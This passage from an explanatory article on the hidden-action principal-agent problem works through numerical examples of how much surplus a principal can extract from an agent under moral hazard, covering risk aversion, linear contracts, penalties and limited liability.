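# Rent extraction by a principal who sets the agent's pay

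## What does the principal control, and what can the agent refuse?

In a principal-agent problem, the agent does some work and the principal owns the result. In the hidden-action version, also called moral hazard, the principal cannot see how hard the agent tries. She sees only the output, which depends partly on luck. She designs a pay scheme, and the agent decides whether to take the job and then how much effort to put in. The scheme is her only way of influencing either decision. Rent extraction concerns how much of the work's value ends up with her and how much he keeps beyond what he could have had elsewhere.

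The phrase "moral hazard" is older than the theory. Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo (2016), in *Moral Hazard*, repeat the story that nineteenth-century fire insurers coined it to distinguish careless policyholders from physical hazards like lightning. The theory now covers much more than insurance. In his Nobel prize lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) lists lawyers and their clients, doctors and their patients, staff and their managers, and chief executives and their boards. "Effort" in this literature therefore means any action that burdens the agent and helps the principal.

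### The order of events

The standard model comes from Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, which extends earlier work by the economist James Mirrlees. It has two players and one round:

1. The principal offers a contract, which is a schedule s(x) giving the agent's pay for every possible level of output x.
2. The agent accepts or refuses. If he refuses, he gets his outside option (whatever utility he could have without her) and the game ends.
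3. If he accepts, he chooses an effort e, at a cost c(e) to himself. The principal does not see the choice.
4. Chance plays its part: the market turns, a machine breaks.
5. Output x appears, and both of them see it.
6. The principal pays the agent s(x) and keeps the rest, x − s(x).

The agent chooses his effort before he knows how chance will affect output. When the principal and agent sign the contract, they have the same information. They agree on how likely each output is at each level of effort, and each knows the other's preferences.

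This last assumption lets the principal work out exactly how hard the agent will work, since she knows what he wants and what she has offered him. His effort is "hidden" only in the sense that she cannot prove it. As Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo explain, a clause requiring hard work would be unenforceable, because no court could tell whether the agent had broken it. Holmström points out that the best contract nevertheless looks as if the principal were a statistician, estimating effort from output and paying according to the estimate, even though in the model she already knows his effort.

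The agent can refuse the principal's offer but cannot make a counter-offer. Carroll (2021), in *Contract Theory*, calls this a stark assumption, and it matters a good deal for how the two sides split the surplus. If they instead bargained and settled on a contract that no other contract could improve on for both, it would be the same contract that a principal making a take-it-or-leave-it offer would give an agent with a better outside option. The value of the outside option can therefore represent the agent's bargaining power, competition among employers and everything else that strengthens his position. If the model leaves the agent with no more than his outside option, part of the reason is that the modeller let only the principal make an offer.

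### The principal's problem

She wants the largest expected output net of pay. She has to get it with a contract that the agent will sign, and with an effort that he will choose for his own reasons once he has signed. In symbols, for a principal who cares only about her average profit, she chooses s(x) and e to

maximise E[ x − s(x) | e ]

subject to

E[ u(s(x)) | e ] − c(e) ≥ ū  (participation constraint)

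E[ u(s(x)) | e ] − c(e) ≥ E[ u(s(x)) | e′ ] − c(e′) for every other effort e′  (incentive constraint)

Here E[ · | e ] is the expected value given effort e. The function u turns the agent's pay into utility, and ū is the utility of his outside option.

It may look strange that the principal "chooses" e, when effort is the one thing she does not control. The trick is that she proposes an effort together with the pay, and the incentive constraint throws out every proposal that the agent would not follow of his own accord. (Both constraints use "at least as large as", so an agent who is exactly indifferent signs and does what she proposes. This is a convention. A penny extra would serve.)

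If the agent gets the same wage whatever happens, he picks the lowest effort, because it is the least burdensome for him. The incentive constraint therefore rules out getting more effort with a flat wage, so the principal has to let the agent's pay vary with output.

If the principal could observe effort and prove it, she could offer what Holmström calls a forcing contract, which penalises the agent for anything other than the right effort. The incentive constraint would then drop out, leaving the first-best, which is the largest possible surplus. Surplus is the value of the output minus the cost of producing it, including the agent's effort and any risk he bears.

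If the principal makes the job harder or the pay less certain, the agent's utility falls. An agent who was already at his outside option will then refuse the contract unless she pays him more. Holmström argues that, through this participation constraint, the principal ultimately bears the agent's burden of extra risk and effort. Both parties therefore have an interest in finding the best contract. Holmström adds that this holds in the model but not necessarily in practice.

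### A small example

In a simple example, a project either succeeds, which is worth 100 to the principal, or fails, which is worth nothing. The probability of success equals the agent's effort e, a number between 0 and 1, and effort costs him 100e². Both parties care only about their average payoff in money, and the agent's outside option is worth zero.

The surplus is expected output minus the cost of effort, or 100e − 100e². More effort raises expected output at a constant rate of 100 and raises the cost at a rate of 200e. The surplus is largest where the two rates are equal, at e = 0.5. Expected output is then 50, the effort costs 25, and the first-best surplus is 25.

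Now let the principal pay a bonus b if the project succeeds and nothing if it fails. The agent's payoff is be − 100e², which is largest at e = b/200. The bonus therefore fixes the effort, and the effort fixes the surplus:

| Bonus | Effort | Expected output | Cost of effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 60 | 0.3 | 30 | 9 | 21 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
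| 140 | 0.7 | 70 | 49 | 21 |

The last column excludes the bonus because the bonus only moves money between the two parties. When the bonus exceeds 100, the agent works so hard that his last bit of effort costs him more than it adds to output.

The principal can also combine the bonus with a fixed payment, either a wage to the agent or a fee the agent pays for the job. The agent gets or pays this sum whether the project succeeds or fails, so it changes how much money each of them ends up with but not the agent's effort.

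### Two ways to measure what she captures

People use "the principal takes everything" for two different situations, and the example is enough to pull them apart.

One measure of rent extraction is how much rent the agent keeps, meaning what he gets above his outside option. If he keeps none, the principal cannot make him any worse off without losing him.

The other is the principal's payoff as a fraction of the first-best surplus. Carroll argues that the principal can get at most the first-best surplus minus the agent's outside option, because the two payoffs add up to the surplus, the surplus cannot exceed the first-best, and the agent must get at least his outside option. In the example, this ceiling is 25.

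Suppose the principal offers a bonus of 20 and charges the agent 1 for the job. He chooses an effort level of 0.1 and expects a bonus of 2, which just covers his effort cost of 1 and the charge of 1, so he earns no rent. She gets 10 in expected output, pays an expected bonus of 2 and collects the charge of 1, which leaves her with 9, or 36 per cent of the first-best surplus.

Suppose instead that she offers a bonus of 60 and charges nothing. He works at 0.3, expects 18 in pay, spends 9 on effort and keeps a rent of 9. She gets 30, pays him 18 and keeps 12, which is 48 per cent.

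So she earns more under the contract that leaves the agent more. The first contract is a poor one for her because there is so little to extract, even though it is perfect extraction judged by the agent's rent alone. The two of them never produced the missing 16, because the bonus was weak. At the extreme, a flat wage of zero leaves the agent no rent and the principal no profit.

(She could improve on both by offering the bonus of 60 and charging 9 for the job, which would give her 21. Whether she may charge him is a separate matter. Limited liability, a floor under the agent's pay, can rule it out.)

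### Risk aversion

In the example, the principal gets a small surplus only if she picks a bad contract. If the agent dislikes risk, her surplus can shrink even when she picks the best contract.

A coin toss that pays 64 on heads and 16 on tails pays 40 on average. A risk-neutral person values it at exactly 40, but a risk-averse person values it at less, because going from 16 to 40 adds more to his utility than going from 40 to 64. If his utility is the square root of the money, for example, heads gives him 8 and tails gives him 4, for an average of 6. A certain payment of 36 would also give him 6, so he would swap the toss for any certain payment above 36. A principal who pays him with the toss therefore spends 40 on average to make him as well off as a certain 36 would. The difference of 4 is the risk premium, which she pays only to get him to accept the uncertainty.

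In a hidden-action problem, the principal cannot observe the agent's effort, so she wants to tie his pay to output so that he works. But output depends partly on luck, so this exposes him to risk, and she must compensate him for it.

Holmström works through a case of this kind. The agent is a repairman whose effort a determines how long a machine runs, on average, before it breaks down. The actual running time x follows an exponential distribution with mean a, and the principal earns x. The repairman gets utility 2√s from pay s, and his effort costs him a². In the numerical version, the best contract when the principal cannot see his effort pays him ¼(x + ½)². He gets 1/16 if the machine breaks at once, and his pay rises faster the longer it runs. Under this contract, he chooses an effort of ½.

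These numbers give the repairman a utility of ¾ and the principal an expected profit of 3/16, or about 0.19. If ¾ is also his outside option, his rent is zero. If she could write his effort into the contract, the same formulas would give a flat payment of about 0.44, an effort of about 0.76, and a profit of about 0.32. With unseen effort she earns only about 59 per cent of that, although in both cases she uses the best contract available to her and holds him to his outside option. Her profit is lower because he makes less effort and because she has to compensate him for bearing risk, which he dislikes.

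### A result that does not seem to fit

In theory, a principal who gets the contract wrong should hurt mainly herself, because the optimal contract is the one that is best for her. The agent should risk less. If the contract already holds him to his outside option, he has no rent left to lose, and he can turn down a worse offer.

*Limited intelligence and performance-based compensation* (Reinwald, Leitner and Wall, 2021) simulates a version of Holmström's model in which the principal and the agent have less information than in the original. The utility of the principal, who sets the terms, was relatively robust to these limits. The agent's utility was highly sensitive to them, even though the agent could refuse the terms.

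## When does the principal capture the whole surplus?

The principal reaches her ceiling, the first-best surplus minus the agent's outside option, if four conditions hold together:

1. She makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer.
2. She knows what effort costs the agent and what his outside option is worth.
3. Payments can be of any size and go in either direction, so she can charge him as well as pay him.
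4. Either she can verify his effort, or he is risk-neutral.

Laffont and Martimort (2001), in *The Theory of Incentives I*, point out that models of this kind also assume, usually implicitly, that a court enforces the contract and penalises whoever breaks it.

### Ordering the effort

The principal captures the whole surplus when effort is verifiable. In the running example, where a success is worth 100 and effort costs the agent 100e², she writes e = 0.5 into the contract and pays him 25, his cost of effort. (If his outside option were worth 5 instead of zero, she would pay him 30.) Expected output is 50, so she keeps 25, the whole first-best surplus. She would gain nothing by requiring more effort. Raising it to 0.6, for example, would add 10 to expected output but 11 to the pay he needs.

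The principal can capture the whole surplus even if the agent is risk-averse. His pay depends on his effort, so it can be the same whether the project succeeds or fails, and she doesn't have to compensate him for bearing risk.

*Moral Hazard: Hidden Actions* (Rasmusen, 2005) describes two other contracts that do as well as a forcing contract when effort is verifiable. A threshold contract pays the agent if he chooses at least the right effort. A linear contract combines a fixed sum with a rate per unit of effort. In the example, the agent pays 25 for the job and earns 100 per unit of effort e, so his pay is 100e − 25. He chooses e = 0.5 of his own accord, because beyond that point the extra pay doesn't make up for the extra effort. His pay is then 25, as before.

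### Selling the job

If effort is hidden, the principal cannot pay the agent 100 per unit of it, but she can pay him 100 if the project succeeds. The project succeeds with probability e, so this payment averages 100e. A risk-neutral agent cares only about the average, so if she also charges him 25 whether or not the project succeeds, he faces the same choice as under the linear contract.

In effect, she has sold him the job. He pays a fee of 25 and keeps whatever the project produces. Stole (1993), in *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts*, calls this selling the enterprise to the agent, and writes the agent's pay as x − k, output minus a constant. At an effort of 0.5, the sale works out like this:

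| | Success | Failure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output, which the agent keeps | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Fee he pays | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| His cost of effort | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| His payoff | 50 | −50 | 0 |
| Her payoff | 25 | 25 | 25 |

The agent chooses the first-best effort because he now bears the whole cost of his work and gets the whole benefit. He is maximising 100e − 100e², which is the surplus itself. The principal has taken that surplus in advance through the fee, and all the luck is now his. (A risk-averse agent would not pay 25 for this gamble.)

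To set the fee, she has to know his costs. If effort really cost him 125e², he could make at most 20 from the job, by working at 0.4, so he would refuse to pay 25 and she would get nothing. If it cost him 80e², the job would be worth 31.25 to him and he would keep 6.25 after paying the fee.

The principal can sometimes capture the whole surplus without selling the agent the whole output. Laffont and Martimort study an agent with only two possible levels of effort, for whom a smaller gap between the pay for success and the pay for failure can be enough. Suppose the agent in the example could work only at 0.5, at a cost of 25, or at 0.2, at a cost of 4. A reward of 60 for success and a fine of 10 for failure, a gap of 70, would then be enough. Working at 0.5 gives him 30 − 5 − 25 = 0 on average, and working at 0.2 gives him 12 − 8 − 4 = 0, so he is willing to work at 0.5 and earns no rent.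 When he can choose any effort between 0 and 1, only a gap of exactly 100 leads him to choose 0.5.

The result also holds for work that produces no saleable output. In *Buying Opinions* (2022), the principal pays an agent to gather information. If the agent is risk-neutral and has no limited liability, she can get any feasible quality of information, short of certainty, while holding him to his outside option. In *Anonymous Contracts* (2026), the principal must offer one common contract to many agents. She can extract the full surplus without limited liability, as long as the agents' chances of success all differ. If the agents have limited liability, large differences between those chances produce the worst cases for her.

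### Outcomes that only a shirker could produce

The principal can capture the whole surplus in two standard cases, when effort is verifiable and when the agent is risk-neutral, but there are others. Rasmusen gives an example based on Mel Brooks's film *The Producers*. Investors hire a risk-averse producer to put on a Broadway show, which has an even chance of success. If the producer is honest, the show earns 500 if it succeeds and loses 100 if it fails. If the producer embezzles, the producer pockets 50, and the show earns 100 if it succeeds and still loses 100 if it fails.

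Revenue of exactly 100 is therefore proof of embezzlement. The investors can pay the producer a flat 100 after revenue of 500 or −100, and punish him severely after revenue of 100. An honest producer is never punished, so he bears no risk. He gets only what he could have had elsewhere, and the investors keep the rest, an average of 100. Rasmusen calls this a boiling-in-oil contract, but a milder punishment also works. With the utility function he chooses, cutting the producer's pay to about 5 is enough to deter embezzlement.

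James Mirrlees found a version of this that does not need certain proof of shirking. In Stole's account, output follows a normal distribution centred on the agent's effort, so a very bad result is possible at any effort but far more likely when he has shirked. The principal pays a flat wage but imposes an enormous penalty after terrible results. By making the penalty larger and confining it to ever rarer results, she can come as close as she likes to the first-best, even with a risk-averse agent. This works only if the penalty has no limit. The running example does not allow anything similar, because the project has only two possible results and neither is such strong evidence of shirking. An agent who works at 0.5 still fails half the time.

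### Why the agent keeps no rent

In every case so far, the principal has held the agent to his outside option. In the standard model, her best contract always does this.

Suppose her best contract s(x) left the agent with utility to spare, at least δ more than his outside option. She could replace it with a contract s′(x) that gives him δ less utility after every output:

u(s′(x)) = u(s(x)) − δ for every x.

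Whatever effort e he considers, his expected utility is now

E[ u(s′(x)) | e ] − c(e) = E[ u(s(x)) | e ] − c(e) − δ.

The pay cut lowers the agent's payoff from every effort level by the same amount, so his preferred effort does not change. He still accepts the contract because his payoff was δ above his outside option. Output is as likely to be high as before, and the principal pays less at every output level, so s(x) was not her best contract. Her best contract must therefore leave the agent with exactly his outside option, which means the participation constraint binds.

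The principal must lower the agent's utility by the same amount in each outcome, which means cutting a risk-averse agent's pay by different amounts. In the coin-toss example, with payments of 64 and 16 and square-root utility, she can cut his pay to 49 and 9, which lowers his utility by 1 in each outcome and saves her 15 or 7. If she instead cut both payments by 7, his utilities would fall from 8 and 4 to about 7.5 and 3, and the wider gap would change his incentives.

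The proof shows only that the agent earns no rent. The surplus can still be smaller than the first-best, as it was with Holmström's repairman.

Grossman and Hart (1983), in *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem*, also count in utility to find the best contract. Earlier work had mostly replaced the incentive constraint with a first-order condition, that a small change in effort makes no difference to the agent's utility. Mirrlees had shown that this is generally invalid, since an effort can meet the condition without being the agent's best choice. Grossman and Hart instead find the cheapest contract that makes the agent choose each effort, then compare efforts by subtracting the cost of each from the output it yields. With the agent's utility after each output as the unknown, the constraints become linear and finding the cheapest contract becomes a convex programming problem, which standard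 methods can solve.

In the first step of the running example, the principal needs a bonus of 200e to get effort e, which costs her 200e² on average. This would leave the agent a rent of 100e², so she charges him a fee of 100e². Her net cost is 100e², the same as if she could order the effort. She therefore loses nothing when a risk-neutral agent's effort is hidden, and she picks e = 0.5 as before.

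### Where the proof fails

If pay has a floor and the agent already gets the minimum after a bad result, the principal cannot cut his pay for that result any further. She could still cut his reward for a good result, but this would weaken his incentive to work. If the floor is low enough, she can capture the whole surplus. In the example, she can leave the agent with no surplus as long as he can lose 25.

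The agent's utility can itself have a floor, a level it never falls below however little he earns. Krulce (1992), in *Efficiency wages and executive compensation*, uses Grossman and Hart's model and rules out such a floor by assuming that utility falls without limit as pay falls.

The proof also requires utility from pay and cost of effort to be separable, so that losing δ hurts the agent equally at every effort. Grossman and Hart allow a more general utility function, g(e) + k(e)u(s), in which effort can change how much utility the agent gets from his pay. Taking δ from u(s) then lowers his utility by k(e)δ, which may vary with effort, so he may no longer prefer the effort that the principal wants. According to Krulce, Grossman and Hart prove that the participation constraint still binds if the utility function is purely additive or purely multiplicative, if there are only two possible outputs,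 or if the principal wants the effort that the agent likes best anyway.

Laffont and Martimort consider an agent who dislikes risk more when he is working hard. If his utility is low, it can be very expensive to get him to accept the uncertain pay that his incentives require. The principal may then spend less overall by raising his pay for every outcome, to a level at which the same uncertainty bothers him less, and this leaves him with a rent. Non-separable utility does not always give the agent a rent. If effort costs him money and his dislike of risk does not depend on how rich he is, the principal can lower his average pay without changing the gap between his pay for good and bad results, until he is no better off than with his outside option.

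These exceptions seem to need special circumstances. Krulce proved that in Grossman and Hart's model the agent gets a rent only if the principal has to stop him from working too hard as well as from shirking. Krulce also ran simulations with randomly drawn probabilities and utility functions that allowed a rent. The participation constraint was binding more than 96 per cent of the time for every combination of parameters tried. Because the draws were not a sample of real jobs, the figure does not show how common such rents are in practice. Still, it makes non-separable utility look like a much less promising source of rent than a floor under pay.

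### Who makes the offer

The principal gets the 25 because, in the model, she makes the offer. Nothing above gives another reason why she should get it.

Suppose the agent proposes the contract and the principal can only accept or refuse. He offers to take over the project and pay her a fee of zero. She would earn nothing from the project otherwise, so she accepts (any positive fee, however small, would make her strictly prefer to). He then owns the output, chooses effort of 0.5 and keeps the whole surplus of 25. The effort and the surplus are the same as before, and only the fee has changed.

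Who makes the offer can change how hard the agent works if he values extra money less when he is richer. Rasmusen shows this in a model with verifiable effort, where the agent's utility is the logarithm of his wage minus the square of his effort. When the principal makes the offer, the agent's effort is 0.77, output is about 57 and the wage is about 37. When the agent makes the offer, his effort is 0.63 and he keeps all of the output, about 49. Because he is richer, he cares less about additional money and takes part of his gain as lower effort. If his utility is instead the wage minus the square of his effort, he works equally hard in both cases.

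When neither party has all the bargaining power, the fee in the running example falls between 0 and 25. A fee of 10 gives the principal 10 and the agent 15, and with equal bargaining power the fee is 12.5. These splits form the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which neither party can gain unless the other loses. The frontier is a straight line here because whatever one party gives up, the other receives in full. Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo explain that raising the agent's outside option step by step traces the same frontier. They also warn that some of the simple model's conclusions may no longer hold when several different principals and agents choose whom to work with.

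In the example, the bonus determines the size of the surplus and the fee divides it. If pay cannot go below zero, the principal cannot charge the fee, so the bonus determines both the size and the division. A bonus of 60 gives the agent 9 and the principal 12, for a total of 21. A bonus of 80 gives him 16 and her 8, for a total of 24. If the agent bargains the bonus up from 60 to 80, he gains 7 and she loses only 4, because the higher bonus also makes him work harder.

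## Does the agent's risk aversion protect him?

In the standard model, a risk-averse agent gains nothing from the risk premium the principal has to pay him, because it only compensates him for the uncertainty. The proof that he keeps no rent also covers risk-averse agents, so when risk aversion makes the surplus smaller, the principal bears the whole loss.

### The linear model

Holmström, like Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo, sets out a model with linear pay in which the loss can be calculated. Output is x = e + ε, where e is the agent's effort and ε is luck, normally distributed with mean zero and variance σ². The principal pays F + sx, a fixed sum plus a share s of the output. Effort costs the agent ve²/2 in money. If he has m left after subtracting this cost from his pay, his utility is −exp(−rm), where r measures how much he dislikes risk. This utility function has constant absolute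 risk aversion, which means that he dislikes a given gamble equally however rich he is.

With this utility function and normal luck, the risk premium is r/2 times the variance of his pay. He gets a share s of the luck, so the variance is s²σ², and the contract is worth as much to him as a certain sum of

F + se − ve²/2 − rs²σ²/2.

(Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo print the last term without the s². It has to be there, since otherwise the risk would cost the same at every share and the best share would always be 1.)

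The agent gains s from each extra unit of effort, which costs him ve at the margin, so he chooses e = s/v. His risk aversion does not affect this choice, because the risk he bears depends on his share, not on his effort.

To find the best share, add the two sides' payoffs together. The pay cancels out, which leaves a surplus of

e − ve²/2 − rs²σ²/2 = s/v − s²/(2v) − rs²σ²/2.

This is largest where 1/v − s/v − rsσ² = 0, so the best share is

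s = 1/(1 + rvσ²).

Substituting this share into the surplus gives (1/(2v)) × s. The first-best surplus is 1/(2v), so the surplus is a fraction s of the first-best, where s is the agent's share of output. The principal then sets F so that the agent gets exactly his outside option.

If v = 1/50, the first-best surplus is 25, as in the running example. With an outside option worth zero, the best linear contracts are:

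| rvσ² | Share s | Effort | Cost of effort | Risk premium | Fixed pay F | Principal's profit | Agent's rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50 | 25 | 0 | −25 | 25 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 40 | 16 | 4 | −12 | 20 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 25 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 0 | 12.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 10 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0 |

Average output equals effort here. If the agent's outside option were worth 3, the principal would add 3 to the fixed pay in every row and earn 3 less.

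The top row shows the principal selling the job to a risk-neutral agent. An agent with rvσ² = 1 would pay nothing for it, because he would bear all the risk and need a premium of 25, which is the entire surplus.

The loss comes partly from the premium and partly from effort that she no longer finds worth paying for. When rvσ² is 0.25, the premium accounts for 4 of the 5 lost. When rvσ² is 4, the premium is again 4, but the lost effort adds another 16, because motivating him is so expensive that she gives him little incentive to work.

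In the second row, the agent's pay averages 20 and his effort costs him 16. The difference of 4 is a risk premium, not a rent, and a principal who withheld it would push him below his outside option. This possibility comes up again with the simulated principals.

(His rent is zero only because she knows r. Suppose she offers the contract in the bottom row to an agent who is really a quarter as risk-averse as she thinks. He makes the same effort, but the risk costs him 1 instead of 4, so he keeps 3.)

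### What the best contract rewards

Linear pay is a restriction, and the principal might do better with a schedule of some other shape. Holmström gave the condition in 1979 that her best schedule has to meet, whatever its shape. For a risk-neutral principal it is

1/u′(s(x)) = λ + μ · f_e(x|e)/f(x|e).

Here s(x) is again the pay for output x. f(x|e) is the probability (strictly, the density) of output x at effort e, and f_e is the rate at which it changes with effort. The constants λ and μ measure how much she would gain if the participation and incentive constraints, respectively, were relaxed slightly.

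On the left, u′ is the utility the agent gains from one more unit of money, so 1/u′ is what it costs the principal to give him one more unit of utility. This cost rises with a risk-averse agent's pay, so a larger right-hand side means higher pay. On the right, the ratio f_e/f is positive for outputs that harder work makes more likely and negative for outputs that it makes less likely. If the principal could verify effort, μ would be zero and the agent would get a flat wage. Holmström proved that μ is positive when effort is hidden, so the agent's pay rises above a flat level after evidence of hard work and drops below it after evidence of shirking. Georgiadis (2022) explains in *Contracting with Moral Hazard* that large payments go to results that are informative but rare, so that the principal seldom has to make them.

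Holmström's repairman shows the condition at work. With his utility of 2√s, the left side is √s. The machine's running time follows an exponential distribution with mean e, for which f_e/f = (x − e)/e². At his effort of ½, the condition becomes

√s(x) = ½ + ⅛ × (x − ½)/¼ = ½ + ½(x − ½).

If the machine runs for ½, the average, its running time is no evidence either way, and the agent gets ¼. If it runs for 1½, he gets 1.

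The condition does not include how much the principal values the output. Pay depends on the evidence about effort, and higher output is not always better evidence of hard work. In an example from Stole, an agent who works hard produces low, middling or high output with probabilities 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, and an agent who shirks does so with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. A shirker is four times as likely as a hard worker to produce middling output, but only 1.25 times as likely to produce low output. The best contract therefore pays least for middling output.

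### Who gains from better evidence?

If pay depends on evidence, the principal should want evidence other than output too. Holmström's informativeness principle gives the test. A second signal y, such as a supervisor's report, improves the contract if and only if it carries information about effort that output does not already carry. The signal is useless when the joint probability splits into two factors,

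f(x,y|e) = g(x,y) · h(x,e),

since y then appears only in a factor that effort does not affect.

Holmström's proof shows why even a very noisy signal is worth the risk it adds. The principal can start from the best contract based on output alone and, for some given output, pay the agent slightly more when y suggests hard work and slightly less when it suggests shirking. He balances the two changes so that the agent's average utility stays the same. Even a risk-averse person is almost indifferent to a small enough gamble, so the change adds almost nothing to the risk premium the principal pays, but it strengthens the agent's incentive to work. The proof assumes that the signal is free, and it does not show how large the gain is.

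Holmström calls a signal valuable if it can make both sides better off. In the proof, though, the gain first goes to the principal, with the agent no worse off, and the agent gets a share only in a further step. A principal who makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer has no reason to take that step.

In the linear model, suppose rvσ² is 4 and better measurement cuts the variance to a quarter of its earlier level, so that rvσ² falls to 1. The principal's profit rises from 5 to 12.5. She responds to the better measure by tying the agent's pay more closely to output, so his effort rises from 10 to 25 and the cost of the risk he bears rises from 4 to 6.25. His rent stays at zero because she pays him just enough to compensate for the extra effort and risk.

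The signal can be about something other than the agent. If a machine can also fail because of a component that the repairman does not control, Holmström shows that the repairman should be paid more when that component caused the failure. Colleagues' results help in the same way when the same luck affects everyone. Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo give a formula for two agents, each of whose output includes a fraction ρ of the other's luck. When rvσ² = 1 and ρ = ½, where σ² is the variance of each agent's own luck, the principal earns about 11.1 per agent if she pays each only on his own output. She earns about 17.2 per agent if she instead pays each 69 per cent of his own output minus 55 per cent of the other's, and adjusts the fixed pay to match, because the deduction removes much of the shared luck from his pay. Neither agent earns a rent under either scheme.

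### Rare and terrible penalties

Mirrlees's scheme of a flat wage with rare, enormous penalties comes from *The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour*, written in 1975 and published in 1999. It would work in the linear model above, where luck is normally distributed and the agent's utility has no lower bound. With such penalties, the principal could get nearly 25 in every row of the table.

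A case with two effort levels shows how. Suppose output averages 50 if the agent works and 40 if he shirks, with a standard deviation of 10 in both cases. Working costs him one more unit of utility than shirking. The principal pays a flat wage unless output falls below a cutoff, when she imposes a penalty. He will work if the penalty, multiplied by the extra risk of incurring it when he shirks, is at least 1. The smallest penalties that achieve this are:

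| Cutoff | Chance of penalty if he works | Chance if he shirks | Penalty, in units of utility | Average loss if he works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 7.4 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 0.13% | 2.3% | 47 | 0.063 |
| 10 | 1 in 32,000 | 0.13% | 760 | 0.024 |
| 0 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 32,000 | 32,000 | 0.009 |

The last column shows the utility that the flat wage has to make up for, which shrinks towards zero. Under a normal distribution, extreme results are very strong evidence. A shirker is 7 times as likely as a hard worker to fall below 30, but 110 times as likely to fall below zero. So the lower the cutoff, the less often the penalty hits hard workers compared with shirkers.

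Every step down the table needs a much larger penalty, so the method stops wherever penalties stop. If the principal could take away at most 47 units, she would get no further than the second row. The limit that matters is on utility and not on money. If the agent's utility is the logarithm of his pay, it falls without limit as his pay approaches zero, so she only has to pay him almost nothing. With the repairman's utility of 2√s, pay of zero gives him a utility of zero, and she cannot take away more than the wage gave him. To be able to take away 47 units she would first have to pay him about 550. (The abstract printed in 1999 describes the agent's utility as bounded, but Holmström's lecture states the result for utility that is unbounded below.)

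The distribution of the repairman's luck also prevents the principal from cheaply deterring low effort with a penalty for only the worst outcome. That outcome is the machine breaking at once, and halving his effort only doubles its probability density, so it is weak evidence of low effort.

Holmström calls Mirrlees's example extremely unrealistic. One difficulty is that the principal might not carry out the punishment, and Rasmusen lists her doing so among the conditions for contracts of this type. In the model, the contract ensures that the agent works, so she knows that any agent she ruins was unlucky. Ordinary incentive pay has a milder form of this problem. As Stole points out, once the agent has made his effort, the risk in his pay no longer does any good, and both sides would gain by replacing his risky pay with a fixed sum before the output appears. But if he expects that, he has no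 reason to work, so the principal must be able to commit to the original terms.

Most of the theory rules out such penalties. Ronen and Yaari (2000), in *Limited-Liability Contracts with Earnings Management*, argue that any study in which the principal falls short of the first-best with a risk-averse agent implicitly assumes some limit on how severely she can penalize him. The resulting floor under his pay can be so low that it never affects the payments she actually makes, but a higher floor does affect them and can leave him with a rent.

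In 1987 Holmström and the economist Paul Milgrom resolved the problem differently, by giving the agent more choices. In Mirrlees's model he chooses his effort once. A real salesperson sees the month's sales add up and can ease off once a bonus is safe, or push sales into the next month when it is out of reach. Pay with a cutoff encourages this, while linear pay rewards every sale equally whenever it comes. Holmström and Milgrom proved that if the agent can adjust his effort continuously as output accumulates, and has constant absolute risk aversion, the best contract is linear in total output. With such an agent, the highest profits the principal can earn are 20, 12.5 and 5.

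### Long relationships

The principal can also reduce the cost of risk by employing the same agent for a long time. Rubinstein and Yaari (1983), in *Repeated Insurance Contracts and Moral Hazard*, study an insurer (the principal) and a client who can spend money on preventing damage. If a single contract covers the full loss, the client spends nothing on prevention, because the insurer pays for the damage anyway. The usual remedy, reviewed by Winter (2023), is to cover only part of the loss and leave the client with some of the risk. Rubinstein and Yaari instead keep full coverage and let the insurer adjust the price according to the client's past claims. They show that this can remove the inefficiency altogether if the contract is repeated indefinitely. The result holds for any risk-averse client and does not require unlimited penalties.

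A long record makes shirking easier to detect because luck averages out over time. Suppose an agent's output averages 50 per period if he works and 40 if he shirks, with a standard deviation of 50. One period's output is weak evidence of whether he worked. Over 100 periods, the standard deviation of his average output is 5, and a hard worker has a 16 per cent chance of averaging below 45. Over 400 periods the chance is 2.3 per cent, and over 2,500 it is 1 in 3.5 million. A constant shirker's chance of averaging above 45 falls at the same rate. Moderate penalties are then enough, because the principal hardly ever punishes the wrong person. Rubinstein and Yaari describe her task as balancing two opposite errors, and a longer record makes both rarer. In 1985, Roy Radner's *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting* extended the approach to players who care less about the future than the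 present, and showed that they can get close to the efficient outcome if they are patient enough.

An agent with savings can also reduce his risk premium by spreading losses over time. If he loses 100 in one period, he can cut his spending by 1 in each of 100 periods instead of by 100 at once. In the linear model the premium grows with the square of the amount at stake, so each period's premium is a ten-thousandth of the original, and all 100 together come to a hundredth. He behaves like someone a hundred times less risk-averse. As long as enough periods remain to spread the luck over, an rvσ² of 4 becomes 0.04, the best share rises from 0.2 to 0.96, and the principal's profit per period rises from 5 to about 24, but the agent's rent is still zero if she sets the terms.

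Whether the agent can spread his pay over time himself affects what kind of contract the principal needs. In *Short-term contracts and long-term agency relationships*, Fudenberg, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1990) ask when a series of short contracts can do as well as one long one. An important condition is that the agent can save and borrow on the same terms as the principal, because he can then do this spreading himself. If he cannot, a long contract has to do it for him. According to Georgiadis, the best long-term contracts spread the reward for a good result by paying the agent more both at once and in later periods.

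## When must the principal leave the agent a rent?

The principal can hold the agent to his outside option only if she can cut his pay and knows how far she can cut it before he refuses. A floor on his pay can prevent the cut, and if he knows his own costs but she doesn't, she can't tell how far to go. Either problem can leave him a rent and shrink the surplus, because she gives up some output to pay less rent.

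### A floor under pay

Take the running example, in which a success is worth 100 and effort costs the agent 100e², and suppose that his pay can never go below zero. His outside option is still worth nothing. The principal pays him nothing after a failure, since a payment there would cost her money and weaken his incentive, and a bonus b after a success. He works at e = b/200, so her average profit is

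e(100 − b) = b(100 − b)/200,

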